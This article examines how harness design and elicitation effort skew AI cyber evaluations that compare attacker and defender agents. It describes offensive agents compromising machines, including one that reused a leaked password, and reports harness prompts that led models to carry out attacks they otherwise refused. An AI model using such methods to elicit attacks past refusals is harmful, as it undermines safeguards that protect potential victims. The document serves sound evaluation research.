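# Equal scaffolding and elicitation effort for AI attackers and defenders in cyber evaluations

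## What are attacker and defender agents, and what is elicitation effort?

AI cyber evaluations measure how well AI systems can break into computers or protect them. Developers and governments use the results when deciding how freely to release a new model. Some evaluations now test both roles to explore whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

Suppose an evaluator tests one language model as both attacker and defender. For the attack, engineers spend three weeks building software around the model. They write and revise its instructions, connect it to scanning tools and watch dozens of trial runs to see where it gets stuck. For the defence, the model gets only a bare command line and a paragraph of instructions. It breaks into 60% of the test machines as attacker and protects 40% of them as defender, and the evaluator reports that AI favours attack.

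That conclusion does not follow, because the job and the software changed together. If the three weeks of engineering added thirty points to the attack score, the model would have broken into only 30% of the machines from a bare command line, and the same test would have favoured defence. The engineering may instead have added nothing, and attacking these machines may really be easier. The two reported numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

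### Model, harness and agent system

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot scan a network or edit a file on its own. The software around it that gives it tools, runs its actions and manages its memory is the harness, which many authors call a scaffold. People use the two words loosely enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to distinguish them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent system" for one model combined with one harness. An attacker agent is an agent system instructed to compromise a target, and a defender agent is one instructed to repair the target or to detect or block attacks on it.

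A cyber evaluation always measures an agent system, not just a model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agents in general, and distinguishes the agent's harness from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades results. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) separates model from harness by running two series of contests. In the first, different models compete inside the same harness. In the second, whole agent systems built on harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex compete against each other.

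The harness does its work in a loop, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes for Codex:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the machine and the task itself.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the harness executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
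4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that illustrates this loop. The attacker agent started with the target's network address and four objectives. The model requested a scan with nmap, a standard tool for finding the services on a machine. The harness ran the scan, and the output listed a file server that accepted anonymous logins, a remote-login service and a web server. With that output in its prompt, the model turned to the file server next. Some loops later, the agent had downloaded a command history containing a database password, found that the password also worked for the remote login, and taken full control of the machine.

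All of those actions passed through the harness. If the harness had cut the scan output short, the model might never have found the open file server, and the evaluation would have scored the attack as a failure.

### The parts an engineer can improve

The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, is the cheapest part to change. Balassone and colleagues told their attacker agent to use the quickest methods available, and their defender agent to back up every file before changing it, keep services running and actively look for intrusions. Some of these instructions restate the rules of the contest. Others are advice, and an engineer can keep testing different advice until the budget runs out.

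Tools matter at least as much. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner et al., 2026) describes a plain attacker harness, which gives the agent a terminal on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and optional web search. Anthropic reports that in a 2025 hacking contest for school students, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window by hand, and moved much faster once it had Kali Linux.

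The same account describes a network-defence contest in February 2025 in which the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of the tool for running terminal commands. Claude placed 10th of 28 teams. In a second contest in March, with a better terminal interface, it placed 6th of 9. The ranks are a poor measure of the improvement, since the second field was stronger and the organisers of the first contest had attacked Claude less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. Anthropic judges that the old tool hindered Claude and the new one helped it manage the network.

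Government evaluators have begun to test how these parts affect results. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia varied the agent's prompt and removed its Python or command-line tools.

On long tasks, an agent can run out of memory because the prompt grows with every tool call and a model can only process a limited number of tokens (the units of text it reads and writes) at once. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version when its length passes a threshold. Anthropic used written summaries for the same purpose, but they failed on one server that played an aquarium animation to anyone who logged in. The animation, which was drawn in text, filled Claude's memory. The harness then passed a summary to a fresh copy of the model, which had no record of trying to log in. An evaluator who saw only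 the score would have recorded this as a failure of network defence.

Planning can be a light addition, such as the Codex tool that the model uses to list its next steps, or a fixed structure that the harness imposes. Fixed structures can be too rigid. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a harness called Incalmo stalled during early reconnaissance because of its task graph, and it found nothing.

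In ARTEMIS, the best harness in that study, a supervisor agent hands tasks to sub-agents. Some of the harnesses it outperformed ran the same model, GPT-5. Anthropic did something similar for defence by giving copies of Claude separate specialities, including network hardening and incident response. Harnesses can also be combined. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports that, with the model held fixed, a combination solved 19 of 33 challenges and the best single harness solved 15.

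Retries help the two roles unequally. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who needs one way in. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*, which is closer to the situation of a defender who must stop every attempt. With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 3, these chances are 98% and 42%. A defender who repairs code before anyone attacks can still retry against a set of tests, so the difference depends on the task as well as the role.

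Self-checking means that the harness makes the agent review its work before submitting. Heldt and colleagues found that, of the twelve scored attempts on unpublished flaws in which an agent claimed a complete repair, nine received less than full credit. In one of their experiments, the harness prompted the agent to review its work when it finished a repair or had used 70% of its time or resources.

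### What each role does

An attacker agent has to find a flaw by reading source code or probing a running service. It then writes an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. On a network, it may also move from one machine to the next, often with passwords it found along the way.

Defensive work is more varied. A defender agent may search logs for signs of an intrusion, repair vulnerable code, harden a host by closing services and tightening permissions, or respond to an attack. In the matches of Balassone and colleagues, one defender agent did several of these within 15 minutes. It found a service running a script in debugging mode, which could have let an outsider execute commands. It saved a copy of the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. It also repaired two flaws in a web application, then monitored the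 opposing agent's attempts, which failed.

Defenders usually also have to pass an availability check, which tests whether the defended service still does its normal job. Without this check, a defender could stop an intruder by switching the machine off. Attackers rarely have an equivalent hurdle. A defender agent will lose points on the check if its harness never lets it test the service after a change.

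Evaluators test attacker and defender agents in three main settings. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the contestant solves separate security puzzles and proves each solution by submitting a hidden string, called the flag. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes the usual format as a large set of challenges, with more points for the harder ones.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which agents can attack or defend without touching real systems. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested defender agents on this kind of testbed against a simulated attack on a small company network. The agents contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials.

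In an attack/defence match, each side attacks the other's services while protecting its own. Balassone and colleagues ran matches in which each team received an identical vulnerable machine and scored points for capturing flags and passing availability checks.

The PocketAgents trials also show that it can be hard to tell whether a failure is due to the model or the harness. Four of the five unsuccessful trials ended because the model's report did not fit the format that the harness required before blocking any traffic. In the fifth, the agent submitted a valid report and decided to take no action.

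### Effort before the run and budget during it

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance on a task through prompts, tools, harness design, sampling or further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists most of these techniques and adds generating several candidate answers from which the harness picks the best. The US standards agency NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation" in its draft guidance, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

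Elicitation effort is the engineering time, expertise, trial runs and money that go into this work before the scored run. The run budget is the tokens, time and information the agent may use during the scored run. Evaluators can equalise one between attackers and defenders without controlling the other.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) fixed the run budget by capping every attempt at $3 of model use, and it left the harness at its default settings. Heldt and colleagues set a three-hour limit for attack and repair tasks, but they chose models and harnesses that had done well on earlier security benchmarks. The time limit does not correct for any difference in how much of the engineering behind those earlier results went into attack and how much went into repair.

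Conversely, an agent's rank can change with its start time alone, even when the model, harness and elicitation effort stay the same. In a CTF in March 2025, Claude started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving house. It placed 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have placed 22nd if it had started on time.

The run budget also includes the information an agent is given. Balassone and colleagues gave both agents 15 minutes, but the defender also got the administrator password of the machine it protected, while the attacker got only an address. A better harness can also let an agent use more of its budget. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the study scored the first ten, while the competing harnesses could not sustain ten hours of work and stopped on their own.

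A little arithmetic shows how unequal effort enters a result. The role gap is the defence score minus the attack score, so positive values favour defence. Let *D* and *A* be the two scores with a shared baseline harness, one plain harness that serves both roles. Let *g*<sub>D</sub> and *g*<sub>A</sub> be the harness gains, meaning the rise in each role's score when a harness built for that role replaces the baseline. Then

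role gap = (*D* − *A*) + (*g*<sub>D</sub> − *g*<sub>A</sub>).

In the invented example at the start, the reported gap was 40 − 60 = −20 points. Suppose the bare command line is the baseline and the attack engineering added 30 points to the attack score. Then *D* − *A* is 40 − 30 = +10, and the difference in harness gains is 0 − 30 = −30. These add up to the reported −20, even though the model scored 10 points higher on defence than on attack when both roles used the bare command line.

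Each gain tends to rise with elicitation effort until it reaches a plateau, where further elicitation no longer raises the score on held-out tasks. The evaluator reserves these tasks for the scored run, and engineers may tune the harness only on separate development tasks. Without that separation, a harness gain may only reflect familiarity with the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that such overfitting can distort a capability estimate just as weak elicitation can.

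### Two uses of the scores

Some evaluators want to know the worst that an attacker could do with a model. They should put a lot of effort into eliciting the attacker agent's capabilities, because a weak harness would make a dangerous model look safe. The AI Security Institute relates the amount of elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that also scales elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The assessment gave that policy 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail on those resources. Estimating the worst case doesn't require a defence score, so unequal effort between attacker and defender doesn't distort the estimate.

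Others want to judge whether AI helps attack or defence more, so the gap between the two roles is the result they want to measure. Anthropic makes a judgement of this kind in its contest report, where it expects defenders to have a harder time in the near term. It bases this on the automation of simple exploits and the old rule that an attacker needs to succeed only once, not on a matched comparison. The report also describes how much Claude's performance depended on its tools in both kinds of contest. A matched comparison needs some form of equal effort, and evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether that means the same harness, the same spending or the best achievable harness for each role.

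The two uses require an evaluator to divide its engineering budget differently. A team worried about misuse will rightly spend most of it on the attacker agent. The resulting attack score is a fair estimate of the threat, but subtracting it from the score of an untuned defender agent gives a misleading result.

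## How much can a harness change a cyber score when the model stays the same?

In published experiments on attacker agents, changing the harness while keeping the model and tasks fixed shifted scores by anywhere from no detectable amount to about 40 percentage points. An experiment that changes one part of the harness at a time is called an ablation.

### From 40% to 95% on InterCode-CTF

The 40-point case comes from InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag challenges released in 2023, when GPT-4 solved 40 of them. At the end of 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They credited ordinary prompting, more tools and repeated attempts.

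That jump is not a pure harness effect, because the model, the tasks and the number of attempts changed as well. The team dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. Its final agent system used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan, and it had five attempts at each task. Fortunately the team also ran an imitation of the original harness on the same 85 tasks, which allows a fairer comparison:

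| Model | Harness | Attempts per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original style | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original style | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Original style | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original style | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | New, without a planning step | 5 | 78 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview as planner | New | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4 solved 40 tasks on both the full and the reduced set, so dropping the 15 tasks alone raised its score from 40% to 47%. Allowing ten attempts raised it to 62% without any engineering. The GPT-4o rows show the effect of the harness. GPT-4o solved 35 more tasks with the new harness than with the old one, a gain of 41 percentage points, with half as many attempts.

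The old harness showed the model only its last five actions and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. The new harness kept the full history and allowed 3,500 characters per result. It ran on Kali Linux with extra tools that the model had tried to use in earlier runs, and it required the model to return its commands in a fixed format. It also had the model write down a thought before each action, a pattern known as ReAct.

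The new harness allowed 30 actions per attempt, up from ten in the old one. This is a difference in run budget, not elicitation, and it probably accounts for little of the gain. An early ReAct version with GPT-4o already solved 83% of the tasks with ten actions, and the final agent system solved four fewer tasks when limited to ten.

Turtayev and colleagues then took their best configuration, which solved 81 tasks, and undid one choice at a time. Without the fixed command format, it solved eight fewer tasks. Removing the planning step, the extra software packages or the long time limit on commands lowered the total by three in each case, which could easily be luck. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered it by ten.

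Each of these losses is much smaller than the 35-task gap between the two harnesses, partly because the ablation never restored the old limits on memory and output. The parts can probably also partly replace one another, since a model that writes down its thoughts before every action can do much of its planning there. An evaluator who tests the parts one by one could therefore conclude that none of them matters much, even though the whole harness raises the score by 40 points.

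More elaborate harnesses did not help on these tasks. The team tried one that explored several lines of attack in parallel and kept the most promising, and it did no better than ReAct with a plan. EnIGMA, an earlier harness that gave the agent special interactive tools, had solved 72 of the full 100 tasks.

Some of the 95% may reflect memorised answers rather than skill. The agents occasionally submitted a flag from a different challenge, which suggests the models had seen some answers in training. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy. Memorised answers would inflate the scores under both harnesses, so they cast more doubt on the 95% than on the 41-point gain.

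Turtayev and colleagues said the benchmark was saturated and recommended harder ones. Evaluators still use it, including in the largest government-run experiment on prompts and tools.

### Removing tools and rewording prompts

That experiment is the joint exercise by the UK, EU and Australian institutes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The institutes ran two open models, labelled E and F, on 79 InterCode tasks and the 40 professional-level challenges in the Cybench benchmark, with ten attempts per task.

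In the baseline for the prompt tests, Model E solved 67.5% of its InterCode attempts and Model F solved 56.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's 95%, because Palisade counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, while the institutes averaged over all attempts. Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45, so Palisade's method would have raised both scores considerably.

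The institutes tested the tools by removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools from the harness. Scores fell a little, but the statistical analysis found no significant effect. The agents found simple ways around the missing tools because Python and the command line were both still on the machine. An agent without command-line tools could run its commands from inside a Python script, and an agent without the Python tool could start Python from the command line.

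Without the Python tool, these detours raised token use on InterCode about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt was high enough to accommodate much of this increase, but with a lower limit, many attempts might have failed. Seah and colleagues suggest harsher tests, such as uninstalling Python. They removed only a convenient route to a capability, and removing the capability itself could have a much larger effect.

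Rewording the prompt did not help either. One variant asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, and another asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a worked example. On InterCode, Model E dropped from 67.5% to 62.0% with the first variant and 62.8% with the second, while Model F dropped from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. These drops may be noise, since the overall analysis found no significant effect of the prompt. On Cybench, both models solved only about a tenth of their attempts under any prompt.

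The institutes tested only two alternatives for each factor, and the uncertainty ranges were wide. Their analysis also pooled results from the two models, although removing the command-line tools reduced Model E's performance more than Model F's.

A harness can have little effect on average across models but still change an individual model's score substantially. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on safety benchmarks, which test for problems such as bias and flattery, not hacking. The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet one harness, which splits a question into pieces and delegates them, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the flattery benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A cyber evaluator who tests a single model therefore cannot assume that a small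 average effect applies to that model.

### Sampling settings

An engineer can also tune how the model samples tokens, which takes far less work than rebuilding the harness. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and top-p restricts it to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*.

Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, varied both settings and the maximum token length on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges. They used the same harness throughout, D-CIPHER, in which specialised agents share the planning and execution. Each configuration had one attempt per challenge.

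Claude Sonnet 4 solved 32 to 34 challenges at most top-p values and 38 at the highest. It also solved 38 at the highest temperature and at the middle token length. The authors conclude from this that strong models benefit from more randomness.

The evidence for that is weak. All three peaks occur at the same default configuration, and if the three comparisons share a single run, one lucky run would produce all three peaks. If every challenge had a two-thirds chance of success, luck alone would typically shift the number solved in a single pass through 50 challenges by about three.

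The change was larger for GPT-4.1, which solved 20 challenges with a maximum token length of 4,096 but only 10 with 8,192. The paper suggests that longer outputs distract the model. This result also needs repeating, but an engineer could easily raise such a limit expecting it to help and lose 20 points.

The choice of model mattered much more than any of these settings. With the same harness and default settings, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 76% of the challenges and Llama 4 Maverick solved 8%.

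### Written advice

Many harnesses now let engineers supply skill files, which are written instructions for a type of task. On SkillsBench, a benchmark of 84 tasks from 11 domains, these files raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average but made results worse on 16 tasks.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same benefit in hacking by re-analysing a study in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 capture-the-flag challenges three times with each of four amounts of written guidance, for 180 runs in total. The model and the tools stayed the same. The shortest version had 591 tokens, mostly tool definitions, and the longest had 36,001 tokens of attack templates, lessons from earlier runs and navigation notes.

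The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs with the version that gave the least guidance, and in 37, 38 and 39 as the guidance increased. The gain of 8.9 percentage points from the least to the most guidance is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −6.8 to +24.6).

The paper's title claims more than this result can support. The interval includes both zero and the 16.2-point average from SkillsBench, so the advice could be useless or about as helpful as usual. Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the effect is zero. They base their argument on token use instead, since the fullest guidance used about 60 times as many tokens as the leanest for a gain that may not exist.

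They attribute the small gain to the agent already learning what it needs to know from the environment. In this study, the tools returned strictly structured findings. A port scan produced a clean list of ports, and an exploit either yielded the flag or failed within seconds. An agent that guesses wrong finds out immediately and can correct itself, so a written warning adds little. In healthcare, where SkillsBench found a gain of 51.9 points, they describe the feedback as weak, late or absent.

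This is plausible, but no one has tested it directly. The agent already solved 78% of runs with almost no guidance, so it may have had little room to improve. Chacko and colleagues propose replacing the structured tool output with raw command-line text. If they are right, skill files should help more in that setup.

Guidance can also mislead an agent. One task required the agent to infer a secret from how long a program took to respond. The agent failed all three trials with the leanest guidance and succeeded in two of three with the attack templates. With the fullest guidance it succeeded in only one, because lessons from earlier runs steered it towards symbolic execution, a method of analysing code that does not suit timing attacks. Three trials per version are too few to prove much, but the transcripts show the agent following the wrong lesson.

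### Do newer models make harnesses irrelevant?

There is a reasonable argument that harness gains should shrink with each generation of models, because a harness that makes a weak model plan its work and recover from its errors adds little to a model that does both unprompted. If so, unequal engineering between attacker and defender would matter less each year.

The best evidence on this question comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's two default harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which the model developers built for their own models. One default is a plain ReAct loop, and the other consults an advisor before each action. Neither Claude Code nor Codex seemed to outperform the defaults with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.

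METR, though, was comparing competently built harnesses. For an earlier study, it had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models. An evaluator would expect such harnesses to tie at a plateau, and the tie is little evidence of how a neglected harness would perform. The result is still useful because the AI Security Institute wants evaluations to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, and that limit may be close when independently built harnesses reach the same score.

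*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the argument more directly by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, for a total of 5,907 runs. One harness was a plain ReAct loop, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. Before collecting data, Starace registered the prediction that the harness would matter less for the most capable models.

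On the easier tasks he was right about the Claude family. The gap in scores between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, the largest. On the harder tasks the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so the largest model depended on its harness at least as much as the smallest. These figures leave out runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's gap on the harder tasks falls from 28 points to 14.

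Some of the 28 points may also come from differences in tools, because the ReAct harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored about 11 points higher on the harder tasks with the plan-then-execute harness (86.0%) than with the three-role one (75.2%).

Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. A model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a harness that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

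Starace cites an older result from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. That 29-point gap is close to the 28-point gap for Opus 4.7, a much newer model. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the gains from elicitation have shrunk.

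So newer models do not always make harnesses irrelevant. The harness's effect seems to depend on whether the model can make up for the harness's weakness during the run. The agents in the joint exercise lost their Python tool and found another way to run Python. GPT-4o could not recover the actions that the old InterCode harness had deleted from its history, or the text that the harness had cut after 500 characters.

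This suggests that harness work will help less when a capable model has a general command line, enough budget and clear feedback. The model can then work out its own procedure, and more prompt-writing may add nothing. Memory, output limits and required formats deserve attention however strong the model is. Task difficulty also matters, because any two decent harnesses will score about the same on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

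### Attack gains and defence gains

All the cyber experiments above measure attack. In the role-gap formula, they help to estimate *g*<sub>A</sub>, the attacker's harness gain, but not *g*<sub>D</sub>, the defender's. CAIBench reports a 2.6-fold spread in its attack/defence matches, but each agent system plays both roles, so the spread cannot be attributed to either role alone.

The defender's gain could be large. In the PocketAgents trials, four of the 18 defence attempts failed because of the format of a report. If a less strict harness had accepted those reports and the agents had then blocked the right traffic, successes would have risen from 13 to 17. This small repair could therefore have raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points, but no one has tested it.

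Attackers also get better feedback than defenders. An attacker who captures a flag knows at once that the attack worked, while a defender who repairs a service can check that it still runs but can't tell from that whether the vulnerability is fixed. This may help explain why agents in the tests by Heldt and colleagues declared faulty repairs complete. If Chacko and colleagues are right that written advice matters most where feedback is poor, it should help defenders more than attackers. They plan a larger set of tasks covering both offence and defence, which could test this.

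## Which side gets less engineering, and how does that distort results?

The defender agent usually gets the weaker harness, but one government competition encouraged teams for two years to build repair systems, and some defence studies use an attacker that only follows a script. Unequal engineering can therefore skew results in favour of either side, depending on which harness got less work.

### Why the effort differs

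Many cyber evaluations are motivated by concern about misuse, which gives a team reason to put most of its engineering into the attacker agent. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) write in *Beyond Success Rate* that security evaluations commonly measure peak offensive ability with a generous budget. They cite the combination of CTFs, cyber ranges and exploit development used to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

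This focus also means that more ready-made test software exists for attack than for defence. Kassianik and colleagues wanted to compare attack on Cybench with defence on BOTS v1, a set of questions about recorded intrusions that the software company Splunk published for a contest among security analysts. They could use an existing version of Cybench in Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, but they found no public Inspect version of BOTS v1 and had to write one.

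Attack harnesses are also easier to tune because they give clearer feedback. An engineer can change the prompt, rerun a set of CTF challenges overnight and count the flags, while a repair harness needs separate tests to check that the flaw is fixed and that the service still works. Threat hunting, which means searching logs for an intrusion that no alarm has reported, gives even less feedback. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* notes that the defender doesn't know how many malicious events exist and so has no clear sign that the hunt is over. The engineer can check the agent's answers only on attacks that someone has already recorded and labelled.

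Some of the strongest defensive harnesses may also be commercial products. Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations, claims 95% accuracy in its customers' networks. An outside evaluator who wants a defender of that quality has to buy one or build a substitute. Evaluators have less of this problem with attackers because ARTEMIS's developers published its code, although they note that some automated attack tools are also closed.

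### Refusals that look like inability

AI companies train their models to refuse some hacking requests, and many add filters that block others. These safeguards affect attacker agents much more than defender agents.

OpenAI measured how often versions of its GPT-5.6 model answered requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of them and the standard version, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026). Vetted defenders can also use Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails through a programme called Daybreak Blue. That version still answered only 2%, so most of the refusals probably come from the model's own training. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they don't measure how many attacks would succeed.

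A refusal is usually a message without a tool call, which ends the run. The grader then finds no flag and records a failure. The score is the same as if the model had worked for hours and got stuck.

Kassianik and colleagues show how much this can matter. They used one ReAct harness for both roles and changed only the tools. Each model attempted the 39 Cybench challenges three times, for 117 attack runs, and refusals counted as failures:

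| Model | Attack runs refused (of 117) | Attack score | Defence score | Role gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 81.0% | −13.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 73.0% | −13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 93.9% | +17.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 92.1% | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 91.4% | +82.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0.0% | 88.4% | +88.4 |

Claude Fable 5 refused every attack run before making a single tool call, so its score of zero does not measure its skill. A reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the newest models strongly favour defence.

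Leaving out the refused runs doesn't fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 runs and refused the other 106, so its success rate on the runs it attempted was 100%. It may have refused the harder challenges, or those that looked most like real attacks. In July 2026 the researchers' account passed an OpenAI verification check, and they reran the same tests with the same harness. Sol then solved 87.2% of the attack runs, and its role gap went from +82.0 to −8.4.

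Sol's defence score fell from 91.4% to 78.8% between the two sets of runs, and the two other GPT-5.6 models lost similar amounts. Something besides the verification had changed, so Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the score changes to the verification alone. But Sol's attack score rose by 78 points, much more than any of the unexplained drops, and fewer refusals are the obvious explanation.

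The size of each gap means little, because Cybench and BOTS v1 differ in difficulty and scoring. BOTS v1 is also old and public, and GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sol each earned about half its points without opening the logs or using any other tool.

Harness design can also affect whether a model refuses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which introduced the ARTEMIS harness, reports that two competing harnesses, Claude Code and MAPTA, found nothing because their models refused the task. The same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, which the paper attributes to ARTEMIS's design and prompts. Part of an attacker's gain from its harness may therefore come from the model's willingness to attack rather than greater skill.

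Defenders run into safeguards too. Fable 5 had refusals in 5 of its 93 defence runs, and Axios reports that many professional defenders see high refusal rates. The problem is likely worst in repair tasks that require the agent to reproduce the flaw first, because that step is an attack.

### Two heavily engineered systems

ARTEMIS is an example of heavy engineering on the attack side. Besides its supervisor and sub-agents, it has a module that writes a new system prompt for each delegated task and another that tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. It takes notes and summarises its progress so it can keep working for many hours.

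ARTEMIS's developers tested the AI agent against ten professional penetration testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Points depended on each flaw's difficulty and severity. A version that used several companies' models found nine valid flaws and scored 95.2 points, behind only one of the professionals. A version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2. GPT-5 scored 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler security harness.

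The model calls cost $944 for the mixed version and $291 for the GPT-5 version, or $59 and $18 an hour. These costs exclude the researchers' time, which is the main part of the elicitation effort. Each configuration ran only once on the network, so luck may account for some of the differences.

ARTEMIS hardly helped on Cybench, where it solved 48.6% of the challenges with GPT-5, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent. The researchers attributed the difference to chance. They had designed ARTEMIS for long operations across many machines, whereas a CTF challenge usually involves one. An evaluator who judged the bias towards attack by the work put into ARTEMIS would therefore overestimate it on Cybench. The bias depends on how much the harness improves results on the tasks in the test, and that improvement can be zero even after months of work.

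The AI Cyber Challenge put comparable or greater effort into defence. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven teams reached the final, and the winner received $4 million. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software.

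The paper on Atlantis, the winning system, has 46 authors, while the ARTEMIS paper has 13. Author counts are a crude measure of effort, and the ARTEMIS team also had to run a study with human testers. Still, defence clearly doesn't always get less engineering, and a large funder can reverse the usual pattern.

The two sets of results can't show whether attack or defence is easier, because one comes from a live network and the other from source code. But comparing either system with an opponent that has only a bare command line would probably distort the result, in favour of defence for Atlantis and attack for ARTEMIS. The finalists had to prove that a flaw was real by triggering it, so some of the engineering in a repair system would also help an attacker.

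### An under-built defender

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) reported that every leading model it tested failed badly at threat hunting. The agent gets a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no hints. It searches the records with SQL queries and submits the exact time of each event it believes is malicious. The logs come from recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with times and names changed so that models can't rely on memory. The benchmark scores the answers against the events that public detection rules identify as malicious.

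To pass, a model has to find at least half of the malicious events for every attack tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. None of the five models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 3.8% of the malicious events on average and reaching 50% on 5 of 13 tactics. The other four didn't reach 50% on any tactic.

All three authors work for Simbian, which also ran a wider test of 11 models. There, according to Black Hat MEA, Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the malicious events at $17.98 per run, and GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07. The 4.49% is easy to confuse with the 46% given for Opus in the company's press release, which comes from the same tests but averages the evidence found for each tactic.

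The benchmark doesn't test attack, but Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the results as a significant gap between offensive and defensive capabilities. Ambuj Kumar, an author and Simbian's chief executive, says in the press release that defence is "fundamentally harder than offense". Both claims compare these defence scores with other evaluators' attack results, which came from different tasks and harnesses.

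Simbian ran the defending models in a simple ReAct loop. According to The Indian Express, they could see only ten log entries at a time, and Black Hat MEA reports a limit of 50 queries per hunt. If each query showed ten entries, an agent could see at most 500 of the database's 75,000 or more entries.

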